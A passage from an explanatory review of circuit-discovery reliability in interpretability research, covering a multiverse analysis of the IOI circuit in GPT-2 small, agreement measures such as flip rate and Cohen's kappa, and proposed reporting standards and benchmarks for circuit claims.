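Anani and colleagues vary the data but keep the researcher's other settings fixed. Two people with identical data can still find different circuits if they choose different settings. Méloux and colleagues got different circuits when they changed a few settings on the greater-than task. In a multiverse analysis, researchers extend this to every choice they could defend, run every combination, and report how much the results vary.

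### Running every reasonable analysis

The method comes from psychology. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) pointed out that a result depends on more than the raw data, because researchers first decide which cases to exclude and how to transform and code the answers. Each set of decisions produces a different data set and possibly a different conclusion. In their main example, on how fertility affects religious and political attitudes, looking at only one of these data sets was misleading.

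In *Multicurious*, Short et al. (2026) describe such choices as often defensible but rarely grounded in strong theory. This description fits circuit discovery, since few researchers have a theoretical reason to prune at one cut-off instead of another.

A multiverse can also show which choice caused a disagreement. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) repeated an experiment comparing optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Which optimizer looked better depended heavily on the learning rate, the size of each adjustment. The paper also examined whether training on large batches of data harms a network's performance on new data, and found that the effect of batch size again depended on the learning rate.

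### 15,840 specifications

In August 2026, a preregistered study applied the method to IOI in GPT-2 small. Its author published the plan before the main experiments. The study varied seven choices, including the metric, the ablation, the objective that guides the search and the random seed, and took every option from a published implementation. Combining these options gave 15,840 specifications, of which 7,561 yielded a circuit.

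A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about properties such as its size and the layers it occupies. The claims follow the format of the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, because the study tests whether two competent analysts would file the same statement. Comparing claims is less strict than comparing edges, since two circuits can differ in many edges and still support the same claim.

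The study uses two measures of agreement:

flip rate = pairs of specifications that give different claims ÷ all pairs

modal share = specifications that give the commonest claim ÷ all specifications

Suppose three of five specifications place the behaviour in early layers and two place it in late layers. Six of the ten possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 0.6. Three of the five specifications give the most common answer, so the modal share is also 0.6. If the other two specifications also disagreed with each other, the flip rate would rise to 0.7 but the modal share would stay at 0.6.

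Across the 7,561 circuits, the flip rate was 73.2% and the modal share was 41.1%. Pairs of circuits typically overlapped very little, with a median Jaccard index of 0.04. The two most common claims were that the behaviour occurs in early layers and that it occurs in late layers.

Those two claims could both be partly right, although they sound like opposites. The circuit of Wang and colleagues has heads from the first layer to the last, so a search that returns only a few edges could find edges at either end. The disagreement also goes beyond early versus late. A flip rate of 73.2% requires at least four different claims, since two claims could not produce a rate much above 50%.

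### Fixing one choice at a time

To see which choices matter most, the study compared only specifications that have something in common:

| What the compared specifications share | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

Using the same ablation barely reduces the disagreement between settings. The metric matters more than any other preregistered choice, but most pairs of settings still disagree when they share a metric. The study concludes that no single choice accounts for the instability.

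The drop in disagreement from fixing one choice can understate how much that choice matters. Suppose two metrics and two ablations lead to four different claims, all equally common. A random pair then disagrees 75% of the time. Fixing the metric lowers the rate to 50%, and fixing the ablation as well lowers it to zero. The small drop from fixing the ablation alone therefore doesn't show that the ablation would matter little if researchers had already agreed on everything else.

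Agreeing on a metric also doesn't guarantee that researchers will choose the better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits, judging their quality by their behaviour on held-out tests. It gives examples in which the worse circuit ranked higher on each of three metrics, including logit difference.

### Why circuit size distorts the totals

Size is the only entry in the table that is not one of the seven choices. A rule fixed in advance determines how many edges to keep, so a circuit's size results from the other settings. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. For comparison, Wang and colleagues' circuit had 1,041 edges when Conmy and colleagues drew it as a set of edges.

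This affects the flip rate directly because size is part of the claim. Two circuits of very different sizes can count as disagreeing even if they lie in the same layers. About 79% of all pairs differ in size, and the study's figures imply that these pairs disagree about 85% of the time.

Size affects the overlap even more. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit, their Jaccard index is 10 ÷ 10,000, or 0.001. Going by the sizes in the study, about 47% of pairs could not have an index above 0.04 even if the smaller circuit were always part of the larger one. The median of 0.04 is thus close to what nested circuits would give, so it is very little evidence that the circuits are rivals. The low-overlap pairs in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* are much better evidence, because the circuits in each pair were similar in size.

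Comparing circuits of the same size avoids both problems. The study did this for its own circuits and for circuits made of randomly chosen edges:

| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
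| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The 27.5% flip rate is an average across circuit sizes. The rate is 34–58% for circuits of up to 2,000 edges and zero for the two largest sizes, so no size has a rate near the average. Leaving out the two largest sizes would raise the average to about 45%. When the study also removed size from the claim, the average across all sizes hardly changed, going from 27.5% to 27.1%.

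A random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small, so only one claim is possible. The same probably happens to the discovered circuits by 5,000 edges. The zeros therefore do not mean that large circuits agree about the mechanism, and we learn almost nothing about IOI from a claim that any sufficiently large circuit would support. This claim may also be the most common one. If all the circuits with 5,000 and 10,000 edges supported it, they would account for most of the 41.1% modal share.

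Pooling circuits of different sizes can be misleading. Over all sizes together, random circuits had a lower flip rate than the discovered circuits, but with size fixed, their average flip rate is higher, at 42.3%. Up to 200 edges, the discovered circuits are clearly more consistent, though the margin is small at 100 edges. From 500 to 2,000 edges, the random circuits are more consistent because they already touch nearly everything in the network, so the smaller sizes are the fairer comparison.

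The rate at a fixed size also doesn't show what would happen if researchers agreed to report circuits of, say, 1,000 edges. The study compared specifications that happened to produce circuits of the same size. Requiring 1,000 edges from every specification would bring in settings that normally produce much smaller or larger circuits, and the resulting circuits might differ more.

### Do the circuits make the same mistakes?

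The copying circuits that Makou and colleagues found in Pythia differed in their edges but kept their accuracy on one another's inputs. If the GPT-2 circuits were interchangeable in the same way, the varying claims would describe one mechanism in different ways. To test this, the GPT-2 study recorded whether each circuit chose the right name on each sentence. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences.

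As with the copying circuits, some of that agreement is bound to happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) uses it to compare image models. For two models with accuracies p and q,

expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

and kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that the two circuits always succeed and fail on the same examples, and a kappa of 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict. The GPT-2 circuits had a kappa of 0.015, which the study treats as evidence that they are not functionally interchangeable.

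The trouble is that accuracy varied as much as size did. It rose from 51% for small circuits, where guessing gives 50%, to 95% for large ones. Kappa means something different at each end:

| Accuracies of the two circuits | Expected agreement | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 51% | 50.0% | 100% | 1 |
| 95% and 95% | 90.5% | 100% | 1 |
| 51% and 95% | 50.9% | 56% | 0.10 |

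The pair in the last row cannot have a high kappa, whatever mechanisms the circuits use. One circuit is wrong on 49% of sentences and the other on 5%, so they must disagree on at least 44%. The multiverse contains many pairs like this, which pull the pooled kappa towards zero.

The study also calculated kappa separately for each size, which removes most of these mismatched pairs. Kappa was still only 0.016 to 0.047, although raw agreement rose from 52% to 92%. This is hardly surprising for the small circuits, because a circuit that guesses has no working mechanism for IOI, and we cannot use its mistakes to judge whether it shares a mechanism with another circuit. Near 100% accuracy, there are few mistakes to compare, and kappa becomes very sensitive to small changes in agreement. One extra percentage point of agreement raises kappa by about 0.1 for two circuits at 95% accuracy, compared with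 0.02 for two circuits at 51%.

Even so, a kappa near zero among the best circuits is a little strange. If some IOI sentences are harder than others, accurate circuits should tend to fail on the same ones. The random seed, one of the seven choices, may also have changed the test sentences. If it did, comparing circuits with different seeds would pair verdicts on unrelated sentences, and kappa would be near zero however similar the circuits were.

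The Pythia results raise the same question. Makou and colleagues found a kappa near zero for circuits from the same frequency band, and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. It would be odd if circuits for the same kind of input had less in common than circuits for different kinds. But two circuits from the same band always came from different runs, and each run had its own sequences. If Makou and colleagues scored each circuit on its own run's sequences, the near-zero kappa doesn't measure how similar the circuits are.

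So the GPT-2 result does not refute the Pythia one. The measures came from the Pythia study, where they also gave low values for circuits that Makou and colleagues consider interchangeable. By "interchangeable" they mainly mean that the circuits passed the transfer tests, and two circuits can both pass those tests while failing on different examples. A low kappa on shared examples would count only against the stronger claim that the circuits do the same computation.

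The circuits were also selected very differently. Those in the four larger Pythia models all did the task well, whereas the GPT-2 multiverse includes circuits that can barely do it. A fairer test would run only the GPT-2 circuits that work well, on the same sentences with the same ablation, and compare their logit differences, which carry more information than right-or-wrong scores.

The study predicted that claims would vary more than behaviour, by at least 10 percentage points. The prediction held over all pairs, where claims differed in 73% of pairs and verdicts in 40%. When size was held fixed, it failed at six of the ten sizes, and at five of those six behaviour varied more than claims did. The author reports both results and says that the pooled one alone would mislead.

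### Which specifications are really rivals?

The study counts every specification as an answer to the same question, which is the main difficulty in using it to settle the dispute between the many-questions and underdetermination views. A disagreement between zero ablation and mean ablation adds as much to the flip rate as a disagreement between two runs with identical settings.

This is reasonable for the study's purpose. Someone who reads that GPT-2 performs IOI in its early layers, with no mention of the ablation, cannot know which question the claim answers. The flip rate measures how much that reader is missing, but the underdetermination view is about how many circuits pass one fully specified test, which the flip rate does not measure.

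A more relevant figure would come from groups of specifications that use the same inputs, ablation and metric and differ only in search method. In one set of comparisons, these groups had only two to five specifications each, and the study's confidence intervals were unusable.

Some defensible settings produce poor circuits. On the copying task, Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG at the same circuit sizes as ACDC. In the four larger Pythia models, the EAP-IG circuits reached only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. A multiverse analysis would give the two methods equal weight because both are published, but an analyst who looked at the scores would favor ACDC.

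About 52% of the specifications did not yield a circuit, partly because one of the seven search objectives did not run on the software library's standard version of the task. The losses were uneven, so some metrics had many more circuits than others. The author followed the rule set in advance and repaired none of the failed specifications, which prevents selective repairs but leaves the imbalance in place.

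*Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* warns that researchers can still add or omit options selectively, and proposes crowdsourcing the list of options. Preregistration stops an author from changing the list after seeing the results, but another author could have preregistered a different one. The 95% confidence interval for the flip rate, 72.5% to 73.8%, does not account for this choice of list.

The study calls its flip rate a lower bound because the library lacks some defensible options, such as Li and Janson's optimal ablation, but adding options could raise or lower the rate. In the example of five specifications split three to two, adding a sixth that agrees with the majority lowers the flip rate from 0.6 to 0.53.

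*CIRCUS* uses the variation differently. It calculates the edge scores once and keeps only the edges that survive every pruning setting. This adds just 5.5% overhead to a single run and produces one circuit instead of a spread of claims. But the result can never be larger than the smallest circuit in the set. On the GPT-2 multiverse, it would return at most 10 edges, so the method needs a narrower list of settings to be useful.

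Finally, these results come from one task in one small model. A larger model has more layers about which claims can conflict, but its circuits might also be easier to distinguish from chance. The author has preregistered a smaller version of the study on Pythia-160m, with 924 combinations and criteria for a failure to replicate, but had not run it when the paper came out. The author promises to report the outcome in a revision, whatever it is.

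## Proposed standards for reporting circuits

The GPT-2 multiverse contained thousands of settings, but readers of a circuit paper usually see the result of only one. Since 2024, researchers have proposed disclosure rules, extra tests, shared benchmarks and a public review system to help readers judge that result.

### Stating what the score measures

Miller and colleagues propose the least demanding standard. They want researchers to report all six ablation choices, the inputs and the metric for each circuit test. They also want the test to match the claim. If a circuit is defined as a set of edges, researchers should ablate edges, and if it specifies token positions, they should ablate at those positions. For the other choices, Miller and colleagues think there is often no clearly correct option, so researchers should decide which task they expect the circuit to perform and choose accordingly.

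They also encourage researchers to report the worst case as well as the average. The single worst score may come from dividing by a tiny logit difference, so the fifth percentile, or the largest raw gap between circuit and model, would be easier to interpret.

Full disclosure lets readers see whether two studies asked the same causal question. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, puts the requirement into a formula. Before running a test, researchers write down the quantity they want to estimate:

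θ = average of Y(x, i) over inputs x drawn from D and interventions i drawn from Π

Y is a score between 0 and 1, D is the population of inputs and Π is the population of interventions. Asiaee uses a network that reads handwritten digits to show why Π matters. Asiaee halved one of the network's layers, from 512 neurons to 256, and compared the smaller network with the original while swapping in activations from other images. When each remaining neuron had a 10% chance of a swap, the best of four methods for shrinking the layer gave a network that matched the original in 99.0% of tests. At 50%, the match fell to 68.9%. A claim that the smaller network is "99% faithful" therefore means little without the swap rate.

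A written description can still be wrong about what the code does. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that was supposed to zero one attention head in GPT-2 small. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by a matrix, which mixes the heads together. Removing one head requires zeroing its 64 numbers before the multiplication. The program instead zeroed 64 numbers afterwards, when each could contain contributions from all 12 heads.

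Huang compared the two versions on a simple copying task. Across all 144 heads, their measured effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Yet a researcher would fill in a reporting form identically for both versions (heads, nodes, zero ablation, all token positions), so the form would not reveal that the causal question had changed. Huang proposes publishing automatic checks with the code to confirm, before the experiment, that the program zeroes the chosen head and leaves the others unchanged.

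### Stating the assumptions

Even a perfectly described test may not single out one circuit. Lin and Liu want researchers to state what they have to assume to get from a good score to a causal claim. They have five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. For a causal claim, name the identification strategy, which is the reasoning that links the experiment to the cause.
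3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, analyse what follows if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

For activation patching, they name three assumptions: that the circuit accounts for all the causal pathways, that patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and that the metric captures the property of interest. The first two are directly relevant to whether several circuits could pass the same test. Stating them tells readers that the researchers have not ruled out other circuits, though it does not reduce the number of circuits that pass.

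Lin and Liu support their case with two audits. In the smaller one, one coder examined ten well-known papers, which Lin and Liu selected to cover several methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions in the text. None tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted it. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support, and three more did so with caveats. The two that separated the score from causal support were both critiques of existing methods.

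The larger audit covered 30 papers and had two coders. Lin and Liu report that none of the papers had a dedicated section, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can hardly show whether a paper has one. The ten-paper audit is therefore better evidence on this point. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26. The number of papers that substituted a score for an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

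Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that papers do not state their assumptions clearly. The low agreement also suggests that reviewers would struggle to enforce the norm. With a numbered section, reviewers could easily see whether authors had listed any assumptions, but they would still have to judge whether the list was serious. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate.

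Lin and Liu use the IOI paper as an example and say that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's backup name movers and its completeness test, on which the circuit did badly in the worst case. The paper therefore contains evidence on the first two assumptions, much of it unfavourable. This is a better argument for disclosure than the one Lin and Liu give, because if Wang and colleagues had written "we assume that ablation does not activate parallel pathways", the conflict with their own results would have been obvious.

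### Measuring the noise

To deal with noise, Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 bootstrap resamples, then reporting the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits and how much the circuits' error varies. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8. Researchers could still publish a circuit that falls short, with a warning about its structure.

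Many of their own circuits would need that warning, including the IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. The subject–verb agreement circuit in the same model would not need it, although that circuit usually had only one edge.

A fixed threshold also treats small and large circuits differently. If two circuits have k edges each and share s of them, their index is

s ÷ (2k − s)

which reaches 0.8 when they share eight ninths of their edges. Two 5-edge circuits that differ in a single edge score 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, and fail. Two 1,000-edge circuits can each have 111 edges that the other lacks and still pass. Even a stable circuit may be one of many that work.

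Méloux and colleagues also ask researchers to look beyond noise by varying the search settings and the strength of the intervention, and to disclose when a circuit appears only under particular settings.

Asiaee addresses noise in the score of a given circuit. Researchers often look at results as they come in and stop when the evidence seems good enough, which gives them many chances to stop on a lucky average. Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for this. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which stay valid however often researchers check the results.

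The simplest kind of confidence sequence is wider than a standard interval. With 2,000 prompts and 95% confidence, a standard interval for a score between 0 and 1 extends about 0.030 either side of the average, if the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. The confidence sequence extends 0.070. Another kind, based on the mathematics of betting, narrows when the scores vary little, and in Asiaee's IOI experiments it extended only about 0.005.

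In those experiments, Asiaee restored the clean activations of 3 to 13 heads of GPT-2 small during a run on a corrupted sentence. The score was the share of the logit difference that this recovered:

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Prompts needed to establish at least 0.90 | Prompts needed to establish at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

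The scores are precise, but they do little to show which heads belong in the circuit. The three heads are name movers, whose clean outputs already carry the right name, so restoring them recovers most of the answer whatever happens upstream. Asiaee also caps scores at 1, so a circuit that overshoots the model on a sentence gets the same score as one that matches it exactly. That would hide the scores above 100% that Miller and colleagues found for the IOI circuit.

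Asiaee's method also lets researchers test likely failures more often without biasing the average. Suppose a type of intervention makes up 10% of Π, but a researcher uses it in half of the tests because they expect failures there. Each of those results is then weighted by 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or one fifth. Targeting did not clearly help in the digit network, where the best version needed a median of 118 tests to show that a match was poor, compared with 88 for ordinary sampling.

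In a checklist, Asiaee asks researchers to state D, Π and the score, report a confidence sequence, describe any targeted sampling, and correct for comparing many candidates. Asiaee says explicitly that following the checklist does not establish whether the proposed mechanism is the right one.

### Controls and transfer tests

Some components will always rank highest in a search, even when the scores are mostly noise, so Huang recommends choosing components on one half of the data and testing them on the other half against matched controls. For the copying task, Huang chose the five heads whose ablation most reduced the log-probability of the right answer. On new sequences, ablating one of these heads reduced that log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. Four of the five were in the first two layers, where any head might matter more, so Huang also drew random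 heads from the same layers and found an average reduction of 0.051. None of the 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen five.

Huang used log-probability because accuracy can hide an effect. GPT-2 small was right on 99.5% of the copying sequences, so a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. The model got none of a set of arithmetic problems right, so its accuracy on them could not fall.

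Those problems served as another control. If the five heads were specific to copying, ablating them should harm copying more than arithmetic, and the gap should be wider than when random heads are ablated. The first experiment gave weak evidence of this (p = 0.078), and a larger one gave even weaker evidence (p = 0.274). Huang concludes that the heads matter for copying but doesn't conclude that they are specific to it. The controls make it unlikely that the heads were chosen by luck, but they don't rule out that another group of heads could do the same.

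Makou and colleagues recommend that researchers who compare circuits score them at edge level, since looser tests restore connections that the search left out. They also recommend running each circuit on every condition before concluding that different edges mean different mechanisms. When they removed the ten distracting words from the copying task, the resulting circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.539 with the originals, but a transfer test gave an efficiency of 96.7%. Removing the words had therefore changed the edges far more than the function.

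When a transfer test finds no difference, readers need to know how small a difference it could have detected. Makou and colleagues calculated this for their main experiment. Depending on the model, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for a circuit's own condition, and could easily have missed a smaller one.

They also advise researchers to report each model separately. When they pooled five Pythia models, the share of edges common to all conditions correlated with circuit size at 0.96. Within individual models, the average correlation was 0.01. The models differed on both measures, and pooling them made one appear to depend on the other.

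### Filing a claim with its modal share

The multiverse study of GPT-2 includes a proposal for regulators. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, sets out a protocol for deciding whether a claim based on a circuit is reliable enough for a provider to file under the EU AI Act. The provider lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes a fixed program that turns circuits into claims. After running all the settings, the provider calculates the modal share of the commonest claim. The claim passes if

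modal share ≥ 1 − α

where α is the share of disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. The provider also reports the flip rate, the settings that produced no circuit, and separate results for groups such as circuits of equal size.

Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. The IOI claim, with a modal share of 41.1%, failed at all three. Mahale also tried a much simpler statement, meant for someone affected by an AI system's decision, that could take only two forms. It still failed, with a modal share of 72.9%.

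The protocol covers every kind of disagreement, but a provider cannot tell from a low modal share whether the disagreement comes from a different question, noise or several working circuits.

A claim can also have a high modal share because it is uninformative. The most common IOI claim, that the behaviour is spread over many components, mostly in early layers, came mainly from circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges. A provider could raise the modal share by using more settings that produce large circuits. Comparing each claim with those from random circuits of the same size would reveal this problem.

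Mahale regards it as an advantage that regulators don't have to decide which setting is correct. They would still have to decide whether the list of settings is complete, because a provider could pass by leaving out settings with conflicting results.

### Benchmarks and public review

A benchmark can prevent disagreements over settings by fixing them in advance. MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, specifies the models, the tasks (including IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions) and the corrupted inputs that supply replacement values. It gives circuits two scores, one for how well they perform the task and one for how closely they match the full model. Both scores cover a range of circuit sizes, so researchers can't improve a method's result by picking a convenient size.

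Two methods with the same MIB score may have found different circuits. Scores alone can't show whether a circuit is the right one, so models with known circuits are useful. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing methods on both MIB and InterpBench, a collection of 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits.

Lan and colleagues mainly propose a website for continuous review. Researchers would post replications, criticisms, negative results and unfinished work there, and use them to write guidelines that anyone could challenge. Much of this material already exists, but it is scattered across forums and social media. For example, someone retested the IOI circuit with a stricter resampling method, recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, and reported this in a comment on a blog post. They also want software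 that records which evidence each claim depends on, so that a problem with one result triggers a warning about every claim that relies on it.

Their motivating example is a dispute about small networks trained on group multiplication. A group is a set of operations, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects, in which doing one operation after another always gives an operation in the set. Each network receives two operations and must output their combination.

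*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explains such networks with matrices. Each operation can be represented as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for its inputs and picks the operation that best matches the product. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead explains similar networks with cosets, which are the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. On its account, neurons register which blocks the inputs belong to, and the network combines this information to narrow down the answer.

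*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025), by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, brought the two accounts closer by describing structure in the networks that both had missed. It also introduced a more demanding test, which is that a good explanation should make it possible to prove the network is accurate without checking every input. The new explanation yielded useful proofs for many of the networks, but the researchers could not get any from the earlier explanations alone.

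Lan and colleagues conclude that both earlier accounts were partly correct but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Better reporting would have made the difference in methods easier to see, but someone would still have had to design a test to tell the accounts apart, because each had passed its own authors' tests.

Lan and colleagues also draw on a precedent from biology. Microarrays measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and the results depend heavily on how a laboratory prepares and processes the samples. In 2001, biologists agreed on MIAME, a list of the minimum information that others need to interpret, reproduce and compare a microarray experiment. It leaves laboratories free to choose their methods. Lan and colleagues want guidelines for interpretability to be similarly minimal, and warn against treating compliance with them as proof that a study is correct.

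The draft checklists include random baselines, several prompt formats, alternative metrics and tests on new kinds of data. In an imagined audit, researchers claim to have found the components that a medical model uses to recognize heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the results but notice that the researchers had measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors use the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent", several of the components have no effect or the opposite effect.

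One draft criterion, removing any component that the circuit can do without, could cause problems when components are redundant. In an OR gate, researchers would have to keep one input and arbitrarily drop the other, and in the IOI circuit they would have to remove the backup heads. Another item on the lists is to test for redundant pathways by ablating several components at once. Researchers can meet both criteria only if they look for redundancy first and report what they removed.

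### A sample report for the IOI circuit

Put together, the proposals make a form that fits on one page. This is how it would look for the original IOI circuit:

| Entry | What Wang and colleagues supply | Reason for disagreement that it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | IOI sentences from 15 templates, with both name orders | Changed question |
| What they ablated | Heads outside the circuit, as nodes, on clean inputs; MLP layers left intact | Changed question |
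| Replacement value | Mean over sentences with three different names, about seven per template | Changed question |
| Token positions | Those that the circuit specifies | Changed question |
| Metric and summary | Ratio of average logit differences, 87% | Changed question |
| Test that matches the claim | Missing: the claim is about connections, but the test ablated heads | Changed question |
| Spread across sentences | Missing | Changed question, if different sentences use different circuits |
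| Confidence interval for the 87% | Missing | Noise |
| Stability under resampling | Missing | Noise |
| Other circuits that pass | In part: a smaller circuit comes closer to the full model | Several circuits pass |
| Redundancy | Backup heads, and a worst-case incompleteness of 3.09 logits | Several circuits pass |
| Identification assumptions | In part: some discussion but no list | Several circuits pass |
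| Transfer between types of input | Missing: no separate scores for the two name orders | Changed question, or several circuits pass |

The paper describes its experiment well and also deals well with redundancy, which many later papers ignore. Most of its gaps concern noise and how well the tests match the claims. Miller and colleagues have since filled several of these gaps by ablating edges, reporting the spread across sentences and scoring the two name orders separately.

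Stability under resampling is harder to report. Wang and colleagues found the circuit by hand, over many experiments, and that work is too laborious to repeat 100 times. Researchers could resample the sentences and recalculate the score, but this would measure the variation in the 87% score rather than in the choice of heads. They could instead give the original data to a second team and see which heads that team finds.

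### Comparing two studies entry by entry

The same form can show why two studies disagree. Conmy and colleagues also looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, using ACDC:

| Entry | Wang and colleagues | Conmy and colleagues | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and task | GPT-2 small, IOI | GPT-2 small, IOI | Yes |
| Components | Heads | Heads and MLP layers | No |
| What they ablated | Nodes | Edges | No |
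| Replacement value | Mean | Activations from a corrupted input | No |
| Token positions | Those specified | All | No |
| Direction and set | Ablate the complement on a clean input | Ablate the complement on a clean input | Yes |
| Main metric | Logit difference | Difference between the full output distributions | No |

The studies use the same model and task but differ on five of the seven entries. A disagreement between their circuits would not by itself be evidence that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for IOI.

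To find out why the circuits differ, a researcher would first draw both on the same graph, because edges to and from MLP layers can't appear in a circuit made only of heads. The researcher would then score both circuits with both tests, which takes much less computation than repeating the searches. If each circuit does better on the test that resembles its own search, the change in question explains at least part of the disagreement.

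If the circuits still differ when both studies use the same settings, the researcher can repeat each search on new samples. If circuits from the two methods overlap as much as circuits from the same method do across samples, noise is enough to explain the difference. But if each method keeps returning its own circuit and both circuits pass the same test, the test does not distinguish between them. Transfer tests and targeted ablations could then show whether the two circuits make different predictions.

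The two low-overlap IOI circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* would have the same entry in every row of the form. A researcher comparing them could skip the rescoring and ask what distinguishes them.

### One protocol or several?

If every study used a shared protocol such as MIB, readers could compare scores directly and see whether a new method improves on an old one. But every study would then be answering the same question. MIB replaces activations with those from a corrupted input, so it doesn't measure the contribution of any signal that is the same on both inputs. The circuit would therefore omit the edge that carries positions in the compiled transformer, and most of the contribution of Yavuz's twelve neurons would go uncounted. This would be the wrong circuit for people who want to know what a model needs in order to do a task at all.

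Fixing a score also encourages researchers to optimize for it. Mahale points to earlier research that raised two common scores for explanations without changing the explanations. It is unclear which setting to fix, too. In the GPT-2 multiverse, the combination of ablation and corrupted input accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, while the metric accounted for 0.7%. Yet the metric had the largest influence on the claims. Standardizing the ablation would therefore make circuit sizes more similar but do very little to make the claims agree.

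Reporting a range of results avoids privileging one question, but it takes more computation. Mahale ran 1,320 searches on one task in a small model. Using a hundred bootstrap resamples requires a hundred searches for every circuit, which is practical with gradient estimates but not with exact measurements in a large model. Researchers also have to agree on which methods to include, because including poor ones exaggerates the disagreement between results and leaving out inconvenient ones hides it.

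A mixture seems more practical than either. Every study could report one standard test for comparison, then add the few variations that bear on its own claim. A study that claims to have found everything a task requires should include zero ablation, while one about how a model chooses between two names could vary the corrupted inputs. Asiaee similarly suggests reporting results for a small family of interventions, from weak to strong. These variations rescore a finished circuit, so they add little computation to the original search. They would not show what another search might have found, so studies that depend on the exact edges would still need to repeat the search.

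### Adoption so far

There is little evidence on how many researchers follow these proposals, several of which are only months old. Lin and Liu's audit covers ten papers that appeared before the norm did, so it shows earlier practice and does not measure adoption.

Researchers have adopted the proposed tools more visibly than the proposed rules. Miller and colleagues released a software library with their recommendations, and Mahale used it to run the multiverse. Mahale also used Makou and colleagues' measures of agreement between circuits. Some studies now report how much their circuits overlap across samples, but on a smaller scale than Méloux and colleagues recommend. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* used three discovery sets, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher drew four samples for each task.

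Lin and Liu want the main machine learning conferences to add their norm to the checklists authors complete when submitting a paper. That would probably do more than voluntary guidelines, since authors would have to respond. When Lan and colleagues published their proposal for a review website in July 2026, they had not yet recruited any users and were considering surveys and workshops to find out whether researchers wanted it.
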